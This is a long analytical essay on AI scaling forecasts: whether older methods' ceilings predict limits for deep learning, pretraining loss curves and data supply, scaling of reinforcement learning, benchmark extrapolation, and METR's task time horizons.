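In the argument with Shulman and Xu, Kosoy's examples compared alpha-beta search with AlphaGo, support vector machines with modern image classifiers, and ELIZA with GPT-3. The question in each case is whether the older method could catch up if it had enough compute.

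Alpha-beta search could match AlphaGo only in principle, because Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far too many for any computer to search. Programmers made alpha-beta work in chess by stopping the search early and estimating who was ahead, partly by counting pieces. Nobody found a rule for estimating who was ahead in Go that was nearly as good. AlphaGo learned to judge positions with neural networks, so it could play well while examining far fewer positions.

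A commenter on Christiano's post compares KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses neural networks, with older Go programs. KataGo reaches a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search, while the older programs, according to the commenter, can't reach that level even on large computing clusters. The commenter says that search methods had changed little and attributes the improvement mainly to hardware fast enough to make neural networks practical. New hardware can therefore overcome a performance limit by making a different method practical, even when it doesn't improve the results of the old one.

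A support vector machine sorts examples into classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It judges how similar two images are with a formula that the programmer chooses in advance. For a given formula and set of images there is one best boundary, and once the program has found it, more compute doesn't help. Kosoy's question assumes the same training data, so the answer is almost certainly no. More images would help, but the machine might need an enormous number to make up for a poor measure of similarity.

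ELIZA can't match GPT-3, however much compute it gets. Its programmers could have written more templates, but that would have taken more human work, not more compute.

### Does deep learning share the causes?

A ceiling in an older method is evidence about deep learning only if deep learning shares the weakness that caused it. The most important cause of the older ceilings was that people fixed the features in advance, and this mostly doesn't apply to deep learning. A neural network learns its own features, and can learn more of them with greater size and more data. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result that learning features makes loss fall faster with compute on hard tasks.

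Deep learning is closer to older algorithms in its memory limits. A transformer can use only the earlier material that fits in its input, and attention takes much more compute as that input grows. Its parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so it can't learn from a long job the way an employee does. Deep learning's need for large amounts of data is a more serious similarity, because the supply of human writing is limited even if a developer can buy more chips.

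Deep learning also includes many designs, so evidence that one design has a limit is weak evidence that deep learning as a whole has one. When the transformer replaced the LSTM, the change was within deep learning, because both are neural networks trained by gradient descent. The standard transformer is now being surpassed too, though to a lesser degree. Chen and colleagues made networks deeper partway through training and found an advantage over a standard transformer of 1.55 times at 1e20 FLOP and 1.8 times at 1.2e21 FLOP.

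The reference class is also biased, because a list of old methods includes only those that researchers have replaced. A method that kept winning would still be in use and wouldn't be on the list. Chess may be unrepresentative too. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that chess has a long, smooth record because no single breakthrough solved it, while in some other fields one paper cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude.

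These points weaken the argument without refuting it. Every method in the debate hit a limit somewhere, and researchers usually couldn't predict where, so it is reasonable to expect that today's exact designs will hit one too. But a forecaster can't infer from this whether that limit lies above or below general capability. Alpha-beta search surpassed the best human chess players but remained far weaker than the best Go players.

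### When the requirement has no finite value

The same record is a bigger problem for Xu's common unit, the compute that 2020 algorithms would need. The fits by Gundlach and colleagues imply that an LSTM would need about 4e18 FLOP to match a transformer trained on 1e17 FLOP, or 40 times as much. To match a transformer trained on as much compute as Grok 4, it would need about 1e32 FLOP, or 200,000 times as much. The second figure extrapolates the curves far beyond the data, but the change in the ratio shows that no single multiplier converts one algorithm's compute into another's.

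ELIZA has no exchange rate between extra compute and better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues note that when an old algorithm's performance levels off, the efficiency gain from a new one becomes undefined, because the old one would need "infinite" compute to match it. Xu's unit would also be undefined if the performance of 2020 algorithms levelled off short of general capability.

A forecaster can set aside some probability for this, say 20%. The forecaster means a 20% chance that general AI needs a new kind of algorithm, which somebody might find next year or in 50 years. But a model that divides the requirement by yearly progress will turn this into a 20% chance that general AI never arrives, because the unit can't express the difference.

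Switching to a newer baseline might make the requirement finite again, but the forecaster would then have to remeasure progress against that baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, assuming that the gain from mixture-of-experts is constant. Applying the 63% rate to a requirement stated in transformer compute would therefore count improvements that nobody had made.

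The first growth rate also depends on training runs getting larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress they studied might amount to only a factor of 20 at 1e16 FLOP, compared with 3,360 at the scale of 2023. A forecaster who expects compute to stop growing should therefore expect slower gains from algorithms too, unless researchers find new algorithms that work well at the scale already available.

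Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that 1e35 FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods, which leaves at most a 10% chance that those methods fail at any scale. Kosoy's examples are a reason to raise that share if "2020 methods" means the exact designs of that year. They matter less if the term also allows researchers to redesign the network as they scale it up, as they did with the LSTM.

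## Whether the loss curves of neural networks flatten

If deep learning is going to stall before reaching general capability, its loss curves might show early signs of it. But people who say that scaling is flattening can mean three different things, each with different consequences for a forecast.

### Three kinds of flattening

A loss curve can flatten because the loss is close to its irreducible floor, so little improvement is left. It can also flatten while the loss follows the same power law as before, because each extra unit of compute then reduces the loss by less. Or the power law can break, so the loss falls more slowly than earlier runs implied.

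The table gives the loss curve from the refitted scaling law for language models, which has a floor of 1.82. The curve assumes that the developer always makes the best split between model size and data.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Improvement on the row above | Distance to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e21 | 2.306 | | 0.486 |
| 1e22 | 2.142 | 0.164 | 0.322 |
| 1e23 | 2.034 | 0.108 | 0.214 |
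| 1e24 | 1.962 | 0.072 | 0.142 |
| 1e25 | 1.914 | 0.048 | 0.094 |
| 1e26 | 1.882 | 0.032 | 0.062 |

In every row, a tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining distance to the floor, but the improvement shrinks from 0.164 to 0.032. Per operation, the last step brings about 50,000 times less improvement than the first. On a graph with linear axes, the curve would look almost flat by the end, even though the law held exactly. The scaling law predicts that each new model costing ten times as much as the last will bring a smaller improvement.

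Beyond 1e26 FLOP, extra compute could lower the loss by at most 0.062, however much is added. This limit applies only to this kind of model on this kind of text.

Suppose the scaling law breaks at 1e24 FLOP and the exponent halves. A run of 1e26 FLOP would then reach a loss of 1.914, which the developer had expected from a run a tenth of the size. A forecast that extended the old curve would be too optimistic, and increasingly so for larger runs.

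Researchers can look for a break by plotting the distance to the floor against compute, with both axes logarithmic. A power law gives a straight line on this graph, and a break bends it. But they have to estimate the floor first, and an error in that estimate can also bend the line. If they estimated it at 1.79, a tenfold increase in compute would appear to remove 32% of the distance at the start of the table but only 26% at the end, and they might report a break that never happened.

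### Why power laws hold, and how they could end

Suppose you want to predict the temperature at any point along a road from a row of thermometers. Halving the gaps between them takes twice as many thermometers. Across a country it takes four times as many, and in a space with d dimensions it takes 2^d times as many. If temperature varies smoothly, each halving of the gaps cuts the error by about the same factor, so the error falls as a power law in the number of thermometers.

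In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri and colleagues model the data as a smooth surface and propose that a network can resolve it in finer detail with more examples or parameters. They call this resolution-limited scaling. In their experiments, merging image categories into broader ones didn't change the scaling exponents, but changing the images or adding noise to them had a strong effect. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the data than on the task. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for much simpler models, whose unusual exponents come from power-law patterns in the data.

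Bahri and colleagues also describe variance-limited scaling, which happens when a developer increases one resource and holds the other fixed. The loss then approaches the best level that the fixed resource allows, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N or 1/D.

On this theory, power-law scaling can end in at least two ways. The developer might run short of data or parameters, or the data might have no finer structure of the same kind left to learn. The theory doesn't predict when either will happen for a language model. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies at least three rival explanations of resolution-limited scaling and calls the causes poorly understood.

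Some researchers fit curves that can bend. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues (2022) join several power laws with smooth transitions. With enough segments this formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past runs is little evidence that it will predict new ones. Caballero and colleagues also tested the formula on runs left out of the fit and found that it extrapolated quite accurately. Even so, no formula can locate a break if the existing runs contain no sign of it.

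A bend can also be gradual. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the loss at compute C with a floor and two power laws:

loss = a + b/C^c + e/C^f

The term with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly, so it eventually makes up most of the loss above the floor. Someone with data only from small runs might see mainly the faster-shrinking term and overestimate how much larger runs would reduce the loss.

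### Estimating a floor from small runs

A researcher with only the first three runs in the table could estimate the floor from how quickly the improvements shrink. The second improvement is 66% of the first. If each later improvement is also 66% of the one before it, the remaining improvements add up to 0.21, and the floor is 1.82.

If the middle run's loss had been 0.005 higher, perhaps because the model saw its training text in a different order, the second improvement would be more than 70% of the first, and the same calculation would put the floor at about 1.75. If it had been 0.005 lower, the floor would be 1.87. An error of 0.25% in one measurement can therefore move the floor by more than the improvement between 1e24 and 1e25 FLOP.

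Predictions for the next few orders of magnitude of compute are less sensitive to these errors than estimates of the floor are. At 1e26 FLOP, the two faulty curves give losses of about 1.85 and 1.91, a gap about half as large as the one between their floors. More runs would reduce the errors, but the floor can also depend on which formula researchers choose. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most methods produce a single best curve with no range of uncertainty, and the simplest formulas can't represent the flat stretch at the start of many real curves.

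### The supply of text

Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*. A person hears and reads about 200 million by adulthood, at least 50,000 times fewer.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year. A developer who increases model size and data in equal proportion would want to double the amount of text every year.

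Estimates of the total stock of text are rough. A commenter in the online discussion *How Well Does RL Scale?* expects natural text to run out when pretraining runs reach 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. The lower figure is only twice the compute used to train Grok 4. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, runs in this range would use about 60 to 180 trillion tokens.

Running out of text would raise the floor on the loss. By the refitted scaling law, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would stay at least 0.016 above the original floor however large it became. That is about half the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, which is clearly the better model. The formula assumes that the model is trained on each token once, but a developer who is short of text can repeat it.

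### Unlimited compute and limited text

Kim's group at Stanford University studied what a developer should do with plenty of compute but too little text. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. The largest model was 140 times the size Chinchilla's ratio recommends for that much text.

The first experiments used the usual remedies, repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both helped up to a point, after which the models overfitted, meaning that they learned accidental details of the training text and got worse at predicting new text. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The lowest loss this approach could reach was 3.75.

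The group then increased weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training and so discourages overfitting. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models were always better, and the losses followed a new formula, where N is in billions of parameters:

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

The exponent is close to 1, as Bahri's theory predicts when one resource is fixed. The fitted floor is 3.43, and the largest model's loss was already within about 0.04 of it.

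Next they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each had a lower combined loss than the 3.43 that a single model would reach at infinite size. They then estimated the loss if both the number of models and the size of each grew without limit.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best loss or fitted floor | Text the usual method would need to match it |
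|---|---|---|
| Repeat the text and enlarge the model | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Add strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Average many models of 300 million parameters | 3.34, or 3.27 with better settings | Not stated |
| Average many models and enlarge each one | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last figure is the least certain. The group got it by fitting a floor for each model size, then fitting another curve to those floors. The 3.43 floor moved by at most 0.02 when they repeated the training with different random seeds, but it comes from only four model sizes. The gain is substantial even without extrapolation, since five averaged models of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text.

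Developers wouldn't have to run all those models to answer each question. The group used eight averaged models to generate extra training text for a single small model, and the small model kept 83% of the benefit.

All the floors in the table come from the same 200 million tokens. A developer who had tried only the usual method might have concluded that a model could learn nothing more from the text, when in fact the method set the limit. A plateau is therefore weak evidence of a limit in the data until people have tried hard to get past it.

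It is less clear how much this helps frontier models. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains, and their fitted curves imply that the gains would continue. But frontier models use tens of thousands of times more text than that. Even if the full factor of 5.17 applied to them, a developer whose need for text doubles every year would use up the savings in a little over two years. People learn a language from far less text than any frontier model uses, so larger savings should be possible, although people also learn from seeing, touching and talking.

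### Pretraining losses at the frontier

Companies rarely publish the losses of their largest models. In November 2026, OpenAI published them for 13 models since GPT-3.5, using a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40%, and the recent model 47%.

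Most of the fall in loss came at the end of the period. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. In this fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

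Many people had taken the slow period as a sign that scaling was over. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and said the field was now returning to research, as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. It is fair to say that OpenAI's losses plateaued in those years, but the plateau didn't last. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes the new figures as confirmation that pretraining still works.

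OpenAI's loss figures show that the loss hadn't reached its floor in 2025. They can't show whether the power law held, because OpenAI plotted loss against date, not compute. If most of its pretraining runs stayed about the same size between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the flat stretch doesn't show what loss larger runs would have reached. GPT-4.5, which was larger, reached 0.876.

The steep fall in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. Better methods can lower the loss at a given amount of compute, so the overall loss could fall quickly even if each method had hit diminishing returns. An upper bound based on the methods of 2020 needs a loss curve for those methods, and no company has published one for runs of this size.

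Some also doubt the measurements. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change could have hidden some progress after GPT-4, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026.

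Losses for Anthropic's models have also fallen over time, according to a curve that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Microsoft's AI chief points out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

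After pretraining, developers improve a model's answers with reinforcement learning, which has its own scaling curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure this curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 problems for testing and measured the pass rate, which is how often the model solved them.

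They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute spent so far, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B equal to 2, close to the value in one of their fits, the model has made 90% of its gain when compute reaches three times C_mid, and 99% at ten times. The curve for a run like this flattens much sooner than a pretraining curve.

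Some design choices raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing rounding differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them. A better formula for turning rewards into parameter changes also raised it substantially. Allowing the model to write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Other choices, such as how to adjust for the difficulty of each problem, mostly changed how fast the model improved.

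The distinction is less clear than it first looks, because a weakness that limits a poor recipe may not matter in a good one. When the group combined their best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed. Even reverting to less precise arithmetic made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The group fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and its predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the estimated ceiling. But doubling the compute is only a modest test of whether the formula can forecast many orders of magnitude ahead.

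Each ceiling is also specific to one model and one set of training problems. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer who reaches a ceiling can therefore try a larger model, longer answers or a better training recipe. As in pretraining, methods that looked best in short runs were sometimes worse in long ones.

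### Ord's argument

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord examined how much capability developers gain from reinforcement learning relative to its cost. He compared two graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. One showed scores on a mathematics competition as reinforcement learning compute increased, and the other showed scores as the model used more compute to answer.

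Using 100 times more compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it about half as much, from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more training compute. Results for o3, the next model, fitted the same pattern.

Ord then compared both with pretraining. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier studies suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times more compute when answering to match the gain from one such jump. If reinforcement learning takes twice as many orders of magnitude, its compute would have to increase a millionfold.

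Developers gained a lot from scaling up reinforcement learning because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, which xAI seemed to have reached with Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord estimates that a further millionfold increase would take about five years of the world's electricity.

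Ord concluded that progress would have to come mainly from models using more compute to answer. The developer pays for that compute every time someone uses the model, but pays for training only once. Ord also argued that the extra compute gives a model more time on a problem without making it more intelligent.

### Replies to Ord

One commenter objected that any model's scores eventually level off as it uses more compute per answer, and that reinforcement learning raises that level, which extra compute can't do. The commenter doubted that Grok 4 without reinforcement learning could match the finished model just by running 100 times longer on each answer.

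Ord agreed that reinforcement learning lets a model make good use of longer reasoning, and said most of its benefit came from this. But he argued that people would then have to pay for the longer reasoning. The commenter replied that a model able to do longer tasks is worth more to its users, who will pay accordingly. Ord doubted this for most consumers, because someone who spends a dollar a day on AI won't pay $1,000 a day for a smarter version. He found much higher prices more plausible for some business uses, such as coding.

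Ord explained the shallow slope by noting that reinforcement learning gets far less information from each operation than pretraining does, because a model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Another commenter questioned this explanation, since if reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, the curve would move sideways and keep the same slope. The slope would be lower only if the efficiency fell as training continued.

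The curve could flatten because answers get longer during training. In a published training run for DeepSeek-R1, they grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If answers keep getting longer at a constant rate, total compute grows with the square of the number of training steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. This alone would halve the curve's slope. Developers could counter the effect by controlling how long the answers get.

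The commenter guessed that reinforcement learning would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, where Ord's figures imply three times as many. A jump worth 100 times more pretraining would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Those are still large increases, but far smaller than the millionfold increase Ord's figures imply. Ord's figure is sensitive to such changes because it comes from multiplying slopes from a few graphs by a conversion rate from other research.

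Later evidence has weakened Ord's forecast more than his measurements. He assumed that pretraining had stalled, but the losses of OpenAI's models have since fallen steeply. He also expected compute to contribute less to progress, but progress up to then had been speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, so it fits his account of early gains that took little compute, but it doesn't show how long those gains could last.

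### From error to capability

Capability sped up during the same years in which OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, as IT之家 reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

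GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Even before reinforcement learning, loss can be a misleading measure of a model's ability because it is an average. Suppose two models each face 100 problems. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 5% on every problem. Model B gives it 90% on 80 of the problems and one in 100,000 on the other 20. Model B has the lower average loss, about 2.4 against 3.0, and does much better with one attempt at each problem. With 100 attempts at each problem and a program to check the answers, model A solves nearly all the problems and model B solves about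 80.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that this second kind of performance matters more for later training, because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward. They measure it by coverage, which is how often a model gives good responses at least a minimum probability. When they trained models to solve puzzles about networks of connected points, the loss kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. The version with the lowest loss wasn't always the best one to train further.

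Loss is still relevant. OpenAI reports that its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after it upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76. It expects more capabilities of similar importance to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, which its models would reach in about five or six months at the rate of progress since February 2026. But OpenAI doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and it says nobody could have predicted which ones would appear at earlier loss levels.

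OpenAI also expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as the loss approaches its floor. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the result of a long calculation, and a model learns to do the calculation, raising the probability it assigns to the right result from 1% to 99%. Its average loss improves by less than 0.0005. Nobody would notice the change on a graph of the losses, although the model can now do a calculation it couldn't do before.

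## Whether capability stalls before it is general

A model's loss may not reveal a new ability, so some researchers predict test scores directly from compute. If scores on every kind of task rose predictably with compute, a forecaster could estimate the compute needed to reach human level on all of them. If capability stalled, scores would stop rising before they reached that level.

### Predicting test scores from compute

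Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They tested the models on twelve standard benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, accuracy Q followed a simple formula:

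−log Q = A/C^α

C is the training compute, and the group fitted A and α separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the results so that random guessing scores zero.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, where Q is accuracy. This is equivalent to taking the square root of Q. A model that scores 6% would then rise to 25%, 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. The gains grow and then shrink, even though the formula stays the same. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that a task is out of reach, and slowing gains near the top don't show that scaling has failed.

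The group fitted the formula to runs of up to 6e21 FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average and by 5.6 points at worst, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. Earlier researchers had usually predicted a model's loss first and then converted it into a score. When the group compared the approaches, two versions of this older method were off by 4.4 and 4.7 points on average, against 1.5 for the direct formula, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

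These predictions are good, but they extrapolate only a short distance. The largest runs used about 4e22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. The formula also works only above a certain scale, which varies by task. When the group trained models on ordinary web text alone, the models scored no better than guessing on programming and mathematics, so compute improved only the abilities that the training data covered.

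A more basic problem is that the formula assumes accuracy would reach 100% with unlimited compute. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling, but only to allow for test questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. A good fit to small training runs therefore can't rule out a plateau at larger scales.

### Capability boundaries

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used a curve that can level off at any score. They collected results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models, most of which developers had trained further after pretraining. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, which they call the capability boundary:

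boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, a and b set where and how steeply the curve rises, and y₀ + L is the ceiling. At 1e24 FLOP, the boundary was 83% on following instructions, 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

Each boundary was fitted to the models of one period and checked against those of the next to see whether it would hold. A perfect boundary would have 98% of the newer models below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of that. On the hard mathematics problems, too many newer models scored above the boundary.

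For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score in mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. The early mathematics boundary was therefore far below what small models could later achieve. Better methods may not explain the whole rise, because developers can use more compute on a model of the same size by training it on more text.

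Zhang and colleagues also reduced the six benchmark scores to three combined factors, which together explain about 95% of the variation between models. Only the first factor clearly rises with pretraining compute. This suggests that extra compute raises a model's overall level but doesn't change the other ways models differ, so a model with very uneven abilities may stay uneven as it grows. However, all six benchmarks are exams with known answers, and people disagree most about other kinds of work.

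### The case for a stall

People who expect a stall think general capability requires things that exams don't test well. Few of them deny that exam scores will keep rising.

One possible obstacle is learning from few examples. Frontier models train on far more text than any person takes in. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that today's models generalise far worse than people do, and that he expected existing methods to keep improving without reaching general intelligence. This matters in work where examples are scarce. A company may have had only three serious failures in its payment system, for instance, and more compute would not provide more real ones.

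Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because text teaches them too little about the physical world. He left Meta to build systems that learn by predicting how the world changes. Those systems are neural networks too, so his argument doesn't imply a ceiling for deep learning as a whole. Even if he is right about language models, a different architecture could overcome their limit as quickly as transformers overcame the LSTM's.

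Another missing ability is learning on the job. A new accountant is slow in the first week, but after six months she knows which clients send their receipts late and which figures her manager always checks. A model whose parameters stay fixed can keep notes and reread them, but it doesn't develop the accountant's skill, and the notes take up context that it also needs for the work. Developers could retrain a model on records of its work, but this would be hard to do for every employer if retraining needs thousands of examples of each lesson. How serious the problem is depends on how much of a job can be written down, which probably varies a lot between jobs.

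In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus emphasizes reliability. He was responding to a widely shared graph of the length of software tasks that models can complete, where "can complete" means succeeding half the time. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row and nobody catches the errors, a model with a 50% chance of success at each task will finish the project about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% it will finish about 11% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. Marcus also points out that success in software doesn't show that a model can watch a new film and discuss the plot sensibly.

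He thinks much of the recent progress came from adding tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from larger models. If he is right, the progress is still real, but it doesn't support a forecast based on making models larger.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. To test this, they had frontier AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

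Such a gap arises because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can check immediately whether a program passes its tests, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. The gap could widen even if ability on open-ended tasks were still rising, only more slowly. One round of rejected papers isn't enough to tell whether that ability has stalled or is still rising slowly.

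### Freelance jobs and easy questions

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of the claim that progress is confined to tasks a computer can check. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

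That is a 16-fold increase in 13 months on work without an answer key, which is hard to reconcile with scaling having already stalled outside programming and mathematics. But each freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a delivery, so an agent can do well on the index without learning over months in a job or deciding which project is worth doing. The best agent also still fails on most of the projects.

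Google researchers tested a different complaint, that models that solve hard problems still fail at things anyone can do. Their benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when answers had to be correct every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

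Suppose for simplicity that the variants are as hard as the originals. A model that is right 97% of the time overall, and always right on 86% of the questions, must be right about 79% of the time on the rest. Its remaining problem is then mostly that it is unreliable on questions it can usually answer. This supports Marcus's complaint about reliability but counts against the stronger view that there is a large set of easy tasks these models can't do at all.

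Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. That fits LeCun's view that models trained mainly on text understand the physical world poorly. But a score in the high nineties makes a fundamental barrier unlikely, at least on questions of this kind.

### How long a task can be

The graph that Marcus criticised comes from METR, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. To estimate it, METR averages the times of people who succeeded or, where nobody did, makes a rougher estimate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve to the system's results that gives its chance of success on tasks of each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Most of the tasks involve software.

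Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

By these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1 and about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Claude Mythos later reached 16 hours.

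Some doublings of AI time horizons are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the easy range, and models have since advanced through a harder range in less time. If Fithian is right, progress has sped up even more than the doubling times suggest.

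Estimates of individual horizons are rough. METR (2026) says its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The trend is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. That uncertainty could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, but it changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

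METR's tasks have become too short to measure the most capable models reliably. In March 2026 it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. A graph that flattened there could mean that METR had run out of hard tasks, not that models had stopped improving. METR's November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

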